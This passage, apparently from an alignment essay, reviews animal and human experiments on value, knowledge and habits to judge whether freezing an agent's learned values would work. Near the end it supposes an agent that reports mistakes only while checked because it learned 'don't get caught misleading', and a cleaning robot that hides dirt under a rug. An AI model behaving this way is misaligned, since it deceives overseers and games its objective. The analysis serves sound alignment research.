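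Practised rats chose normally without much of their orbitofrontal cortex, although it contains many value neurons. The signals there may have had no part in the choice, or other regions may have held the same information and taken over. In the second case, freezing the values would be difficult in practice, because an engineer would have to find every copy that matters.

None of these possibilities shows that values and knowledge are separate. The same maps would result if every region learned its own mixture of the two, with no source and no common direction. Recordings alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a few interventions could.

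One experiment would be to push a region's activity along its value direction and no other. If the animal then chose as though an option had improved, but its expectations about what comes next stayed the same, the direction would be real and the brain would be using it. Repeating this in several regions would distinguish signals that drive behaviour from those that only accompany it. To find regions that copy their value signals from elsewhere, researchers could start by briefly silencing the suspected source while recording from other regions. If those regions lost their value signals but still represented odours and positions, they had been receiving the value signals from outside.

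The most direct test would block learning in the synapses onto one set of value neurons without changing the neurons' activity. The experimenter would then try to teach the animal a new route to a familiar food and a liking for a new food. If the animal learned the route but not the liking, the block would have frozen its values without stopping it from gaining knowledge, at least for as long as the experiment lasted. If it learned both, the synapses that store its values would have to be somewhere else, and if it learned neither, the blocked synapses would have to store knowledge as well.

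## Experiments that try to change value without changing knowledge

Freezing an animal's values while its knowledge changes requires separate control over the two. Researchers have tested for such control in brains, mostly in the opposite direction, by changing how good something is for an animal and then checking whether the animal still uses what it knew before.

### Spoiling a food

The standard method is outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever delivers a food pellet. While the rat is away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, either by letting the rat eat until it is full or by following the food with a drug that makes the rat ill. The rat then returns to the lever for a test in which pressing delivers no food. If its training was fairly short, it presses less than a rat whose food was not made unappealing.

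The experimenter withholds food during the test because a single spoiled pellet could teach the rat to stop pressing. With no food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. Suppose the rat expects a press to bring a pellet 90% of the time and the pellet is worth 5, so pressing is worth 4.5. If the pellet's value falls to −2, the value of pressing immediately falls to −1.8, while the 90% expectation stays the same. A rat that had stored only a value of 4.5 for the lever would keep pressing, as rats often do once long training has made pressing a habit.

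The rat's value for the food changes while the fact it learned survives. This supports the view that the two have separate content and that the value can be changed without changing the fact. The rat might still store both in the same synapses. The version that uses illness also has a weakness, because a rat that falls ill after eating has learned a fact about the food, and its new dislike may follow from that fact. Feeding the rat until it is full is a better test because the rat learns nothing new about the pellets.

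Fullness also changes dopamine signals without further training. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, taught rats that a cue predicted food and then let them eat their fill. Dopamine release at the cue quickly fell, although the cue and the food had not been paired again. *Reward Bases* discusses a similar experiment with two levers, one for food and one for sugar. After rats ate their fill of one reward, the dopamine response to its lever was already lower on the first trial. A critic that learns only from experienced reward would need to receive the unwanted reward again before lowering its forecast.

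### Learning a fact and using it

Zhou and colleagues reported that rats need the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to adjust normally in this way. *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior* (Liu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the front and back of this region have different functions in people.

On the first day, 48 volunteers learned which abstract pictures led to a pleasant food smell and which led to clean air. Some smells were sweet and others savoury, but people could do the task without remembering which picture went with which smell. On the second day, they ate a large meal, about 670 calories on average, that matched one of the smells. They then chose between pictures that had led to sweet smells and pictures that had led to savoury ones, without receiving any smells as they chose. Someone who had just filled up on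 pizza, for example, should now prefer the pictures that had led to the smell of cake.

The researchers disrupted brain activity with magnetic pulses, either before the learning or before the meal. For 23 people, they aimed at a spot on the side of the frontal lobe with strong connections to the front of the orbitofrontal cortex, and for 25 people, at a spot with strong connections to the back. Everyone completed the two-day procedure three times, with new pictures each time, and one round used only sham pulses.

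| Target and timing | Effect on choosing pictures for the unwanted smell |
|---|---|
| Back, before the meal | More often than with sham pulses (p < 0.001) |
| Front, before the meal | No significant effect (p = 0.655) |
| Back, before learning | No significant effect (p = 0.24) |
| Front, before learning | More often than with sham pulses (p = 0.015) |

The meal made the matching smell less pleasant whether or not people received real pulses beforehand. People whose posterior network had been disrupted therefore knew they no longer liked the smell, and they had learned the pictures normally the day before, but they seem to have had trouble combining these two pieces of knowledge. Liu and colleagues conclude that the front of the region helps people learn which picture leads to which smell, and the back helps them use this knowledge to work out a picture's current value.

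The second half of that conclusion has better support. Pulses given before the meal had significantly different effects in the two groups (p = 0.006), but pulses given before learning did not (p = 0.37), so the experiment doesn't establish that only the front matters for learning. The effect of disrupting the front before learning also shrank over the three rounds, and brain scans detected no change in the back region's connections.

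If the conclusion is right, the brain derives a picture's value at least partly from a remembered fact and what the person currently likes. An engineer who froze the brain's stored values for pictures would then miss much of what determines people's choices.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A rat in a devaluation experiment once valued the food and has usually been full before, so it might remember what food is worth on a full stomach. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ruled this out by putting rats into a bodily state they had never experienced.

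Twelve rats each had a small tube that could squirt liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of one wall with a sound, and eight seconds later the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the ocean. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever by nothing. Pressing the levers didn't change what the rats got. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

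One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as though it is badly short of salt, and the next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any previous day. They treated the sugar lever and the third lever as before, so the drugs had not just made them more excitable.

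The rats had never tasted very salty water while short of salt, so they could not have learned that it would be pleasant. In over 80% of them, the lever also triggered the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good. When they tasted the salty water later that day, these movements were 40 times as frequent as before. After the rats' salt levels returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted such salty water again.

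Preferences for places can reverse in the same way. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When both compartments were empty, rats short of salt preferred the salt-water compartment and normal rats preferred the plain-water one. After the experimenters swapped the two groups' bodily states, the preferences reversed.

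In both experiments, a rat remembers that a lever or a place goes with salt, even after salt's value to the rat changes completely. These results support separate content and one-way control more strongly than devaluation results do, because the rats had never experienced the new value.

### Where did the new value come from?

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. If we ignore later rewards, the lever's current pull is

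V = r + log κ

Here V = r + ln κ, where r is the learned value and κ measures how strongly the body's present state boosts it. In the normal state κ is 1, so the salt lever's V is its learned value, −3. If κ rises to 100, V becomes −3 + 4.6 = 1.6 and the rat approaches. But the same boost would also raise a sugar lever from 3 to 7.6 and a neutral lever from 0 to 4.6, which didn't happen. The boost has to apply to salt alone, so the brain must have stored more about the salt lever than the number −3.

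Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, take this to mean that the rat knew the lever predicted a salty taste and computed a new value for the lever from that knowledge and the state of its body. The old, negative value could not have made it approach the lever.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes agrees that the rat's expectation stayed the same. He attributes the change to the steering subsystem, which in his model can respond differently to the same expectation when the body needs salt. He objects to calling this "model-based", the usual term for planning with a world model, because the rule "if short of salt, then salt is good" is innate and does not predict anything.

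*Reward Bases*, with its separate value for each type of reward, offers a third explanation, which needs no planning. The brain weights these values by current need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the salt lever predicts 5 units of salt. If the weight on salt is −0.6, the lever's value is −3. When the body runs short of salt, the weight rises to 0.8 and the lever's value becomes 4. The sugar lever predicts no salt, so its value stays the same. A simulation of this model reproduced the rats' behaviour, while a standard temporal-difference learner kept avoiding the salt lever.

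| Explanation | What the rat learned in training | What changed on the test day |
|---|---|---|
| Dayan and Berridge | The lever predicts a salty taste | The rat recomputed the lever's value |
| Byrnes | A forecast of salt | The innate response to that forecast |
| *Reward Bases* | How much salt to expect | The weight on salt |

The three explanations are more similar than their terms make them seem. In each, the rat has learned what is coming, and its body determines how much it wants that. The change also required no learning in any of them, so freezing the rat's learned values would not have prevented it.

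A rat's reward function depends on the state of its body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) recorded dopamine neurons while rats tasted salty water. The neurons' activity fell below its resting level in normal rats, but after salt depletion it peaked higher than it had for sugar. An engineer can build an artificial learner whose reward function does not change in this way.

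### When knowledge doesn't reach the value

Rats often fail at tasks that look much like the salt experiment. In one that Byrnes describes, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before the training pressed the lever much more.

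The first group knew what the lever brought, and their brains had innate circuits that make drinking good for a thirsty animal, but that knowledge did not activate the circuits. Byrnes suspects the reason is timing. The salt lever appeared seconds before the squirt, whereas these rats had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of bodily reactions fade over such delays, while forecasts of valence extend much further ahead.

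An unplanned result in one of these studies supports him. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full, but they rarely opened the flap to the food. Opening the flap, the last step before eating, changed as soon as their hunger did. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon and later vomited from too much wine. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt sick only when he came close to the stalls. Byrnes has since called his account oversimplified, because after gagging on the fruit a person may feel queasy just thinking about it.

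A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is harder to explain as planning. One group of rats pressed a lever to open a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the lever opened the door to plain water. The experimenters made both groups crave salt and tested them with the doors shut. If the rats had worked out what the lever would bring, the first group should have pressed more, but both groups pressed equally. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and the resulting excitement drove whatever action came to mind.

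This result counts against the idea that rats recompute the value of an action from knowledge of its outcome. It also seems hard to reconcile with the simplest version of *Reward Bases*, in which temporal-difference learning should pass the expectation of salt back to the press. Dayan and Berridge limit their claim to cues and allow that actions may need direct experience of the new value. Byrnes's account fits both experiments, but it needs an added assumption about delays. He concedes that the rats may have been mildly short of salt at times while growing up and learned from slightly salty food that salt is good in that state, which might explain the salt result instead.

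So whether an animal's values can change separately from its knowledge can depend on a delay of a few seconds. The same rat can keep its knowledge and act on an updated value at the flap while still acting on an outdated one at the lever.

### Switching what a memory means

The experiments described so far changed the body or the food. Researchers can also intervene on the cells that hold a memory, called an engram. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) uses the term only if silencing the cells impairs the memory and switching them on brings it back.

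Redondo and colleagues (2014) used this technique to reverse the valence of a memory. They made the cells that were active during an experience sensitive to light, so that light could reactivate them later. Some male mice received electric shocks in a chamber, and others spent time with a female. The shocked mice then avoided a place where the light came on, while the others preferred it. Next, they reactivated the cells while each mouse went through the opposite experience, so that a mouse with a memory of shocks now met a female.

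The outcome depended on which cells the researchers had made sensitive to light. With cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps to tell places apart, mice that had avoided the light now sought it, and those that had sought it now avoided it. With cells in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear and reward, the response did not reverse.

Redondo and colleagues also found that the functional connections between the dentate gyrus cells and the amygdala cells had changed. In terms of the linear critic, the dentate gyrus cells behave like features, and their connections to the amygdala behave like part of the readout. This is the best evidence for separate storage in this group of experiments, but it is incomplete because a test of approach and avoidance doesn't measure how much the mouse still remembers about the place.

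Other evidence suggests that hippocampal cells carry knowledge beyond a single response. In *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026) trained mice on a task whose rules depended on the context. When the researchers reactivated the memory of one context, the mice applied that context's rules instead of making one fixed movement.

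But part of the hippocampus treats good and bad experiences differently. In *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022) examined the ventral hippocampus, which connects closely with areas involved in emotion. They labelled cells active during foot shocks in one colour and cells active while a male mouse met a female in another. The cells for the good experience were mostly towards the back and those for the bad one mostly towards the front, with the two types mixed in between.

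Sweetened milk also tended to reactivate the cells for the good experience, and being held still also tended to reactivate the cells for the bad one. Milk and a potential mate have little in common except that mice like both, so these cells seem to respond partly to valence. The two groups of cells also differed in which genes were active. Compared with cells for a neutral experience, 1,104 genes differed in the cells for the good experience and 474 in the cells for the bad one, including 262 that differed in both. The groups of mice were small, typically three to six animals.

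These results are compatible with those of Redondo and colleagues, who worked on a different part of the hippocampus. But they mean that the hippocampus as a whole can't be cleanly classed as holding knowledge rather than value. Even in the ventral part, a cell's label doesn't determine what it does. Shpokayte and colleagues found that stimulating the cells' endings in the amygdala or nucleus accumbens could make mice approach or avoid a place, whereas stimulating the cell bodies was not enough. Which of the two behaviours the endings produced could also change.

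Colón and colleagues conclude from such studies that the dentate gyrus can link the same context to opposite emotions, unlike structures with hardwired valence. In one experiment they describe, reactivating the cells for a good memory while a fear memory was open to revision disrupted the fear, but reactivating cells for neutral or bad memories did not. They caution that researchers have studied fear memories far more than reward memories, so it is too early to say how general this flexibility is.

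### People who know better

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can leave people able to say what would be sensible but prone to choose badly. The best-known patient, E.V.R., had an operation for a brain tumour at 35. He remained highly intelligent but lost jobs, went bankrupt and made a series of poor personal decisions. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested his social knowledge and found that he could list reasonable ways to handle a situation and predict their consequences as well as healthy people could.

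Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues then studied such patients with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional large losses left a player with a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card, but their losses were smaller, so a player gained a net $250 over ten cards. Healthy people gradually moved to the second pair, while the patients kept returning to the first. In a 1997 experiment, three of six patients could explain which decks were bad but still chose them.

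Damasio thinks that bodily feelings normally mark options as good or bad, and that the damage cuts knowledge off from these feelings. If he is right, the patients have kept their knowledge but lost the use of their values, which would support the idea that the brain stores the two separately.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) proposed a simpler explanation, that players have to unlearn an early preference for the bad decks, which begin with several wins and no large losses. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. These patients can evidently learn which decks to prefer, but may have trouble revising a first impression. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more carefully and found that they usually know which decks are better by the time they choose well, so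 earlier studies had underestimated what players know. This weakens the claim that feelings guide people before knowledge does, but it doesn't explain why a patient who knows which deck is better still chooses a worse one.

The card game therefore shows that people's choices can conflict with what they say they know, but it is weaker evidence that the damaged area stores values. Lesions are also imprecise, because they destroy connections that pass through the area along with the cells in it.

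### The direction that freezing needs

Devaluation, salt hunger and the reversed memories all change value and leave knowledge in place. Freezing would have to keep values fixed while knowledge changes, which is harder for the linear critic because its values change when its features do. As far as anyone can tell, the salt experiment did not change the features, since the rats recognised the same lever and expected the same taste before and after the injection. These interventions also last hours or days, whereas a freeze would have to last for the rest of the agent's life.

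A better test would work in the opposite direction, by changing how an animal perceives something it already values. Suppose a rat learns that a scent means food before it can tell that scent from a second one. Experimenters could then block learning in the synapses thought to store the rat's values and expose it to both scents until it can tell them apart. If the rat still sought the first scent as eagerly as before, the scent's value would have survived a change in knowledge. If its interest faded or moved to the second scent, learning to tell the scents apart would have changed the value without any direct retraining.

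Some existing results come close to this direction by accident. If Fellows and Farah are right, the patients who could name the bad decks had learned new facts but kept their early liking for those decks. The rats that pressed a lever for food when they were full also kept an old value after their situation had changed. In both cases, the value of a means (a deck or a lever) stayed fixed, to the disadvantage of the patient or animal. A designer would want to preserve the value of the end and let the value of the means change with the facts.

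Animals routinely learn new things without changing how much they value simple goals such as food. A rat that learns a new route to food doesn't like the food any less, because its tongue and gut detect food in much the same way whatever it has learned about the maze. Innate circuits can attach value to a salty taste for the same reason. A designer who wanted an agent to keep valuing honesty would have no such fixed signal to rely on, because the agent has to learn what honesty is.

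## Habits, with and without stored values

A rat that has pressed a lever for long enough often keeps pressing after the food has become worthless to it. One theory attributes this to a stored value that is out of date. Another holds that the habit contains no value, only a tendency to repeat the action. Freezing values would therefore stop habits from changing only if habits are stored values.

### Two rules for learning a habit

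In the first theory, a habit is a cached value. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes an agent that uses rewards and punishments to estimate the long-run worth of each action in a given situation. It then acts on those estimates without consulting its current needs or its knowledge of what causes what. In the simplest version, each time the agent takes an action and receives a reward r, its estimate Q for that action changes by

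Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed the alternative in 2019. They replace the value with a habit strength, H, which lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to one action in one situation. When the agent takes that action,

H ← H + α(1 − H)

If the agent does something else in the same situation, a 0 replaces the 1 and H shrinks. The rule has no term for reward.

Suppose α is 0.1 and H starts at 0. The first press raises H to 0.1, the second raises it to 0.19, and after 20 presses it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If Q also starts at 0 and every press brings a reward of 1, Q equals H after each press. The two differ only after the food has lost its value.

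| What happens | Q for pressing | H for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The rat presses 20 times, for a reward of 1 each time | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The food becomes worthless while the rat is elsewhere | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The rat then presses 10 more times and gets nothing | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Or it returns to the lever 10 times and grooms instead | 0.88 | 0.31 |

Both theories therefore predict that a well-trained rat will press at the start of a devaluation test. But an unrewarded press weakens a cached value and strengthens a value-free habit. H also doesn't record how good the food was, so if each press had brought a reward of 5, Q would have reached 4.4 and H would still be 0.88.

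### What repetition can explain

A rat with only habit strengths would repeat whatever it did first, so the theory pairs them with a goal-directed system that uses values. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe an agent that chooses by a weighted mixture of values and habit strengths, with less weight on values as habits grow stronger. Every action strengthens the habit of repeating it, even when the goal-directed system chose it, so an action chosen often enough for its value becomes a habit.

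Suppose, for illustration, that pressing is worth 1 to a hungry rat, grooming is worth 0.3, and the rat has no habit of grooming near the lever. After 5 presses, H is 0.41, and values might have 80% of the control. If the food then becomes worthless, pressing scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08 and grooming scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the rat grooms. After 50 presses, H is 0.99, and values might have only 20% of the control. If the food becomes worthless at that point, pressing scores 0.80 and grooming 0.06, so the rat keeps pressing even though it doesn't want the food.

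The same mixture accounts for perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices whatever the feedback. A cached value falls after a disappointing result, which should make repetition less likely, whereas H rises each time the action is chosen. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities were swapped. The goal-directed system soon preferred B, but the habit system still favoured A long after the swap and changed only once the agent was regularly choosing B.

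Miller and colleagues also draw on evidence from the brain. Researchers can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed by inactivating particular regions, so the two seem to depend on different circuits. Signals for cached values largely overlap with signals for planning, in regions that goal-directed behaviour needs. If habits were cached values, those signals should appear in the habit circuits instead. Miller and colleagues therefore group cached values with planning, as two ways of using value, and put habits in a separate system.

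### Tests in people, and objections

Reward and repetition normally go together because people repeat choices that are rewarded. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, separated them with two new tasks. In one, how often people chose an option varied independently of the size of its reward. In the other, people followed instructions about what to choose and received no reward for any choice. People showed stronger habits at test for options they had chosen more often in training, and habit strength had little relation to value-based measures.

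*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) also reports a bias towards repeated actions that does not depend directly on past rewards. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) fitted models to people's responses and found that habits grew with the number of repetitions alone.

These laboratory effects may not be what we usually mean by habits. Nebe and colleagues found no overlap between the experimental measures of habit they compared, and no association between those measures and the habits people reported in daily life. They also note that only one laboratory study had made people insensitive to devaluation through long training, and that two larger studies failed to replicate the result. This is a difficulty for the cached-value theory too.

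Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, accept the rule for H but object that the rest of the model needs an arbitrator in the brain to set the weights, for which there is little evidence, and doesn't explain why habitual choices are fast. In their own model, preferences for the available actions build up until one reaches a threshold, and habit strength gives an action a head start. A strongly habitual action therefore reaches the threshold quickly, before the agent's goals have much influence.

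They simulated rats with 40 or 240 trials of training, using a learning rate of 0.04. After 40 trials, the habit strength was just under 0.75, and devaluation sharply reduced lever pressing. After 240 trials, the habit strength was close to 1 and devaluation made little difference. When the simulated rats trained on two levers for two foods, neither habit rose much above 0.5, and they still avoided the lever for the devalued food after long training, as real rats do. So the value-free rule can work without the arbitrator.

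Eder and Dignath (2019) raise a different objection in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. They argue that insensitivity to value isn't built into habits but depends on the system that controls them. In one of their experiments, people learned that certain symbols went with red or yellow lemonade, and separately learned which key earned each drink. Seeing a symbol then made people press the key for the matching drink more. The experimenters then spoiled one lemonade with a bad-tasting additive. When people had to drink their earnings straight after each block of the test, the symbol for the spoiled drink no longer increased pressing for it. When they could take the bottles away, the symbol lost its effect in the first block but regained it in the second.

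Eder and Dignath conclude that many studies found insensitivity because their devaluations were too weak. But their experiment doesn't refute the value-free theory. Nobody had pressed a key in response to a symbol before the test, so that habit had a strength of zero under the rule for H. The experiment does suggest that a strong enough reason can suppress an automatic tendency, which the theory allows if the weight on values can rise again.

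### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

If repetition trains habits, the brain needs a signal that compares what the animal does with what it usually does. The bracketed term in the rule for H is such a signal. For an action with a strength of 0.88, 1 − H is 0.12, and for an action the animal has never taken in that situation, it is 1. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) call this difference an action prediction error and report that dopamine carries it to the tail (rear end) of the striatum.

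Their mice started each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which set off half a second of overlapping tones. Water was available at a port on one side if most of the tones were low, and at a port on the other side if most were high. The researchers made the task harder by mixing high and low tones more evenly.

The tail matters for both learning and performance. In expert mice, a drug that silenced it impaired their choices, while the same drug in the dorsomedial striatum did not. Researchers also destroyed the tail in eleven mice before training, and these mice learned more slowly than ten controls and never became as accurate. Destroying only the tail's dopamine supply had similar effects and didn't slow the mice's movements. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in strengthening synapses impaired learning when given during training but did not affect expert mice. So the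 tail's role in learning goes beyond helping mice carry out what they already know.

A fluorescent sensor then measured dopamine in the tail and in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose sharply with reward and dipped when reward did not come. In the tail, it hardly responded to reward but rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, even on trials without a sound and while the mouse explored an open arena. Sounds played during exploration had no significant effect.

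A signal that reflected only movement would stay the same as long as the movement did. Greenstreet and colleagues tested this by changing how predictable a movement was or how much reward it brought.

| Change | Dopamine in the tail, at the movement | Dopamine in the ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse practises the task | Shrank | Response to the sound grew, after an initial fall |
| The mouse repeats its last response to the same sound | Smaller | Larger response to the sound |
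| White noise replaces the familiar sound | Larger | Smaller response to the sound |
| The reward is unexpectedly large or missing | No significant change | Changed as a reward prediction error should |
| One port begins to pay three times as much | No significant change | Changed with the expected reward |

Changes in the speed and angle of the mice's turns could not explain the decline with practice. The white-noise result is especially informative because the movement was familiar and only its pairing with the sound was new. White noise produced no significant response in the tail when mice heard it outside the task, so the rise was not a reaction to an unfamiliar sound.

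The groups were small, mostly six to ten mice. Greenstreet and colleagues also excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, because they judged that the optical fibres had missed the tail of the striatum. Microscopy confirmed this in the six they checked. Excluding mice based on their reward responses could make the tail look less responsive to reward than it is, though the microscopy on most of them reduces this concern.

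### What the signal can teach

To test whether this dopamine trains anything, the researchers used light to release extra dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain. They did this while a mouse sat at the central port, on trials where the sound pointed to the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that side. They were no more likely to choose it on the trials with stimulation, so the light didn't trigger the movement directly. Releasing dopamine in the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect.

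The results reversed when the mice could choose freely between the ports. Stimulating the ventral striatum made them prefer the port paired with stimulation, but stimulating the tail of the striatum did not. Mice also neither sought nor avoided a place where they received tail stimulation. Stimulating the tail therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement without making anything attractive. Natural variation in dopamine release is consistent with this. After a larger release in the tail, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its path was more similar to the previous one.

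An agent can't learn the task from this signal alone. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated an agent with only a value-free controller, and its performance stayed at chance. At first it went left and right equally often for every sound, so it strengthened both habits equally and kept choosing both sides equally often. An agent that learned only from reward mastered the task, and an agent with both systems learned it faster. In the combined agent, reward first created a preference for the correct side, and repetition then strengthened it.

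Real mice developed in a similar way. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training. The effect began to grow consistently only once a mouse chose correctly on more than about 65% of trials. To reproduce the eventual dependence on the tail, the researchers let the simulated actor's weights decay when reward prediction errors were small. The critic still predicted reward, but the value-free controller took over the choices.

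It is unclear whether these associations are habits in the sense of the devaluation experiments. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025) describes the signal as a likely mechanism for habits, but adds that the team is still testing whether habits depend on it. The tail of the striatum also responds to threats, as Greenstreet and colleagues observed in some of the same mice. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

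### Freezing the critic leaves habits free

Suppose the rat from the maze has a frozen critic, and someone walls off the left corridor for 40 trips. The rat's world model learns about the wall, so the rat goes right each time. With α at 0.1, its habit of turning right at the fork rises from 0 to 0.99. When the wall is removed, the world model updates and the critic still ranks the left corridor higher. But if habit now has most of the control, the rat keeps going right. This change in behavior is permanent, and it required no reward and no change in the rat's values.

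Freezing cached values would not prevent this. Freezing the actor, which Hayden and Niv's account of choice seemed to require, would not prevent it either, because the actor learns from reward prediction errors and H does not. In the mouse model, an engineer would have to stop learning in the critic, the actor and the value-free controller.

Habits can also preserve the effects of a value that no longer exists. If an engineer edits the critic so that the rat no longer wants food, an H of 0.88 still turns it towards the food box. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest thinking of such associations as storing an action's long-term value, since they formed while the animal was pursuing something it valued. They did form that way, but nobody could recover the value from them, because the same 0.88 could come from a reward of 1, a reward of 5 or a wall.

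Freezing the habits as well would keep behavior stable but wouldn't preserve the reason for it. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the mouse study, compares a habit to always ordering the same sandwich at a local shop. The customer first picked it because it tasted good and now orders it by default. If the shop changed the recipe, a customer with a frozen habit would keep ordering the sandwich forever, even if it tasted worse.

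The problem is worse for the agent that might learn either "don't mislead" or "don't get caught misleading". While people are checking its work, both motives lead it to report its mistakes. After 20 reports, the habit has a strength of 0.88 in either case, and freezing it would keep the agent reporting its mistakes in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar situation, the habit has a strength of 0, so the agent would act on its motive instead. An engineer who had seen only the reports could not tell which motive that was.

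The stability of habits could still be useful, because a good habit might protect an agent's conduct from brief disturbances in its values. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding part of the primate brain, where associations between stimuli and actions last for more than 100 days without reinforcement. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* (2022) describes a related model in which habits fade more slowly than they form. But the same stability would make bad habits slow to correct.

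### New knowledge can trigger or silence a habit

A habit strength is tied to an action in a situation, and the world model determines which situation the agent believes it is in. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* describes habits as associations in memory that let a context bring a response directly to mind. In one experiment, mice became less accurate when white noise replaced a familiar sound, because their habit was tied to the old sound, although they still knew how to turn and where the water was.

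Learning can have the same effect without any change in the world. Suppose a rat has a habit, with a strength of 0.88, of approaching anything it classifies as grain. Its world model then learns to distinguish wheat from barley. If the old unit comes to represent wheat and a new one represents barley, the rat keeps its habit for wheat but has none for barley. Conversely, if the rat learns to classify an unfamiliar seed as grain, it will approach the seed the first time it sees one. In both cases H stays fixed while the behaviour changes, just as a frozen readout can give new values when its features change.

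Whether a new fact changes a habit depends less on how important the fact is than on whether it changes how the agent classifies what is in front of it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver who knows that roadworks have closed the usual route but still turns into it at the junction. The driver's world model contains this fact, but the junction looks the same and triggers the same turn.

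### Byrnes's proposal for weakly updated habits

Byrnes doesn't think an engineer has to freeze habits along with everything else. He sees them as a cache for results that planning regularly reaches. An agent that always recharges its battery before a long job could work out each time why this helps, but it saves effort if recharging comes to seem good in itself. In the version of his 2023 plan that limits later updates instead of stopping them, habits could therefore keep updating weakly.

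This assumes that weak updates keep habits weak, but in the value-free theory a low learning rate only delays strong habits. With a learning rate (α) of 0.001, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the original model, H still reaches 0.88 after about 2,100 repetitions, or 35 hours at one a minute. The engineer would have to limit how much habits can influence choices, however strong they become, and the agent would then lose some of the speed that makes habits worth having.

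The proposal also depends on habits summarising good plans. A planner that pursues fixed desires will mostly repeat actions that serve them, but repeating forced choices and mistakes also builds habits, as the walled-off corridor shows. Designers would have to make the agent check its habits against its plans from time to time.

Finally, an engineer has to be able to update habits without updating desires. This is difficult in Byrnes's own account, where a habit such as reaching for a phone is just another positive valence, so updating habits would mean letting part of the critic keep learning. The proposal would be easier to carry out if Byrnes were wrong about this and Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig were right that habits have their own strengths and their own error signal. An engineer could then freeze the critic while habits kept updating.

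## What freezing values does when concepts change

An engineer who freezes a critic fixes a list of weights. Those weights apply to concepts, such as "grain" or "smile", and the world model goes on revising its concepts for as long as the agent lives. This leads to the main argument against freezing:

1. To be useful, freezing has to keep what the agent values fixed.
2. Learned concepts specify what the agent values.
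3. Useful learning changes those concepts.
4. Therefore, freezing the readout alone does not keep the agent's values fixed.

A defender of freezing can dispute any of the three premises, or add something to the freeze so that the conclusion no longer applies.

### Does a freeze have to keep values fixed?

Designers may not need values to stay fixed, because their main aim is to stop the critic from learning that exploiting flaws in the reward function brings more reward. A frozen readout can't learn this, however the agent's concepts change. But changes in the world model can still lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot has a frozen liking for clean floors, and its concept of a clean floor drifts towards "a floor where the sensor detects no dirt". It will then push dirt under the rug, even though its critic has learned nothing from reward.

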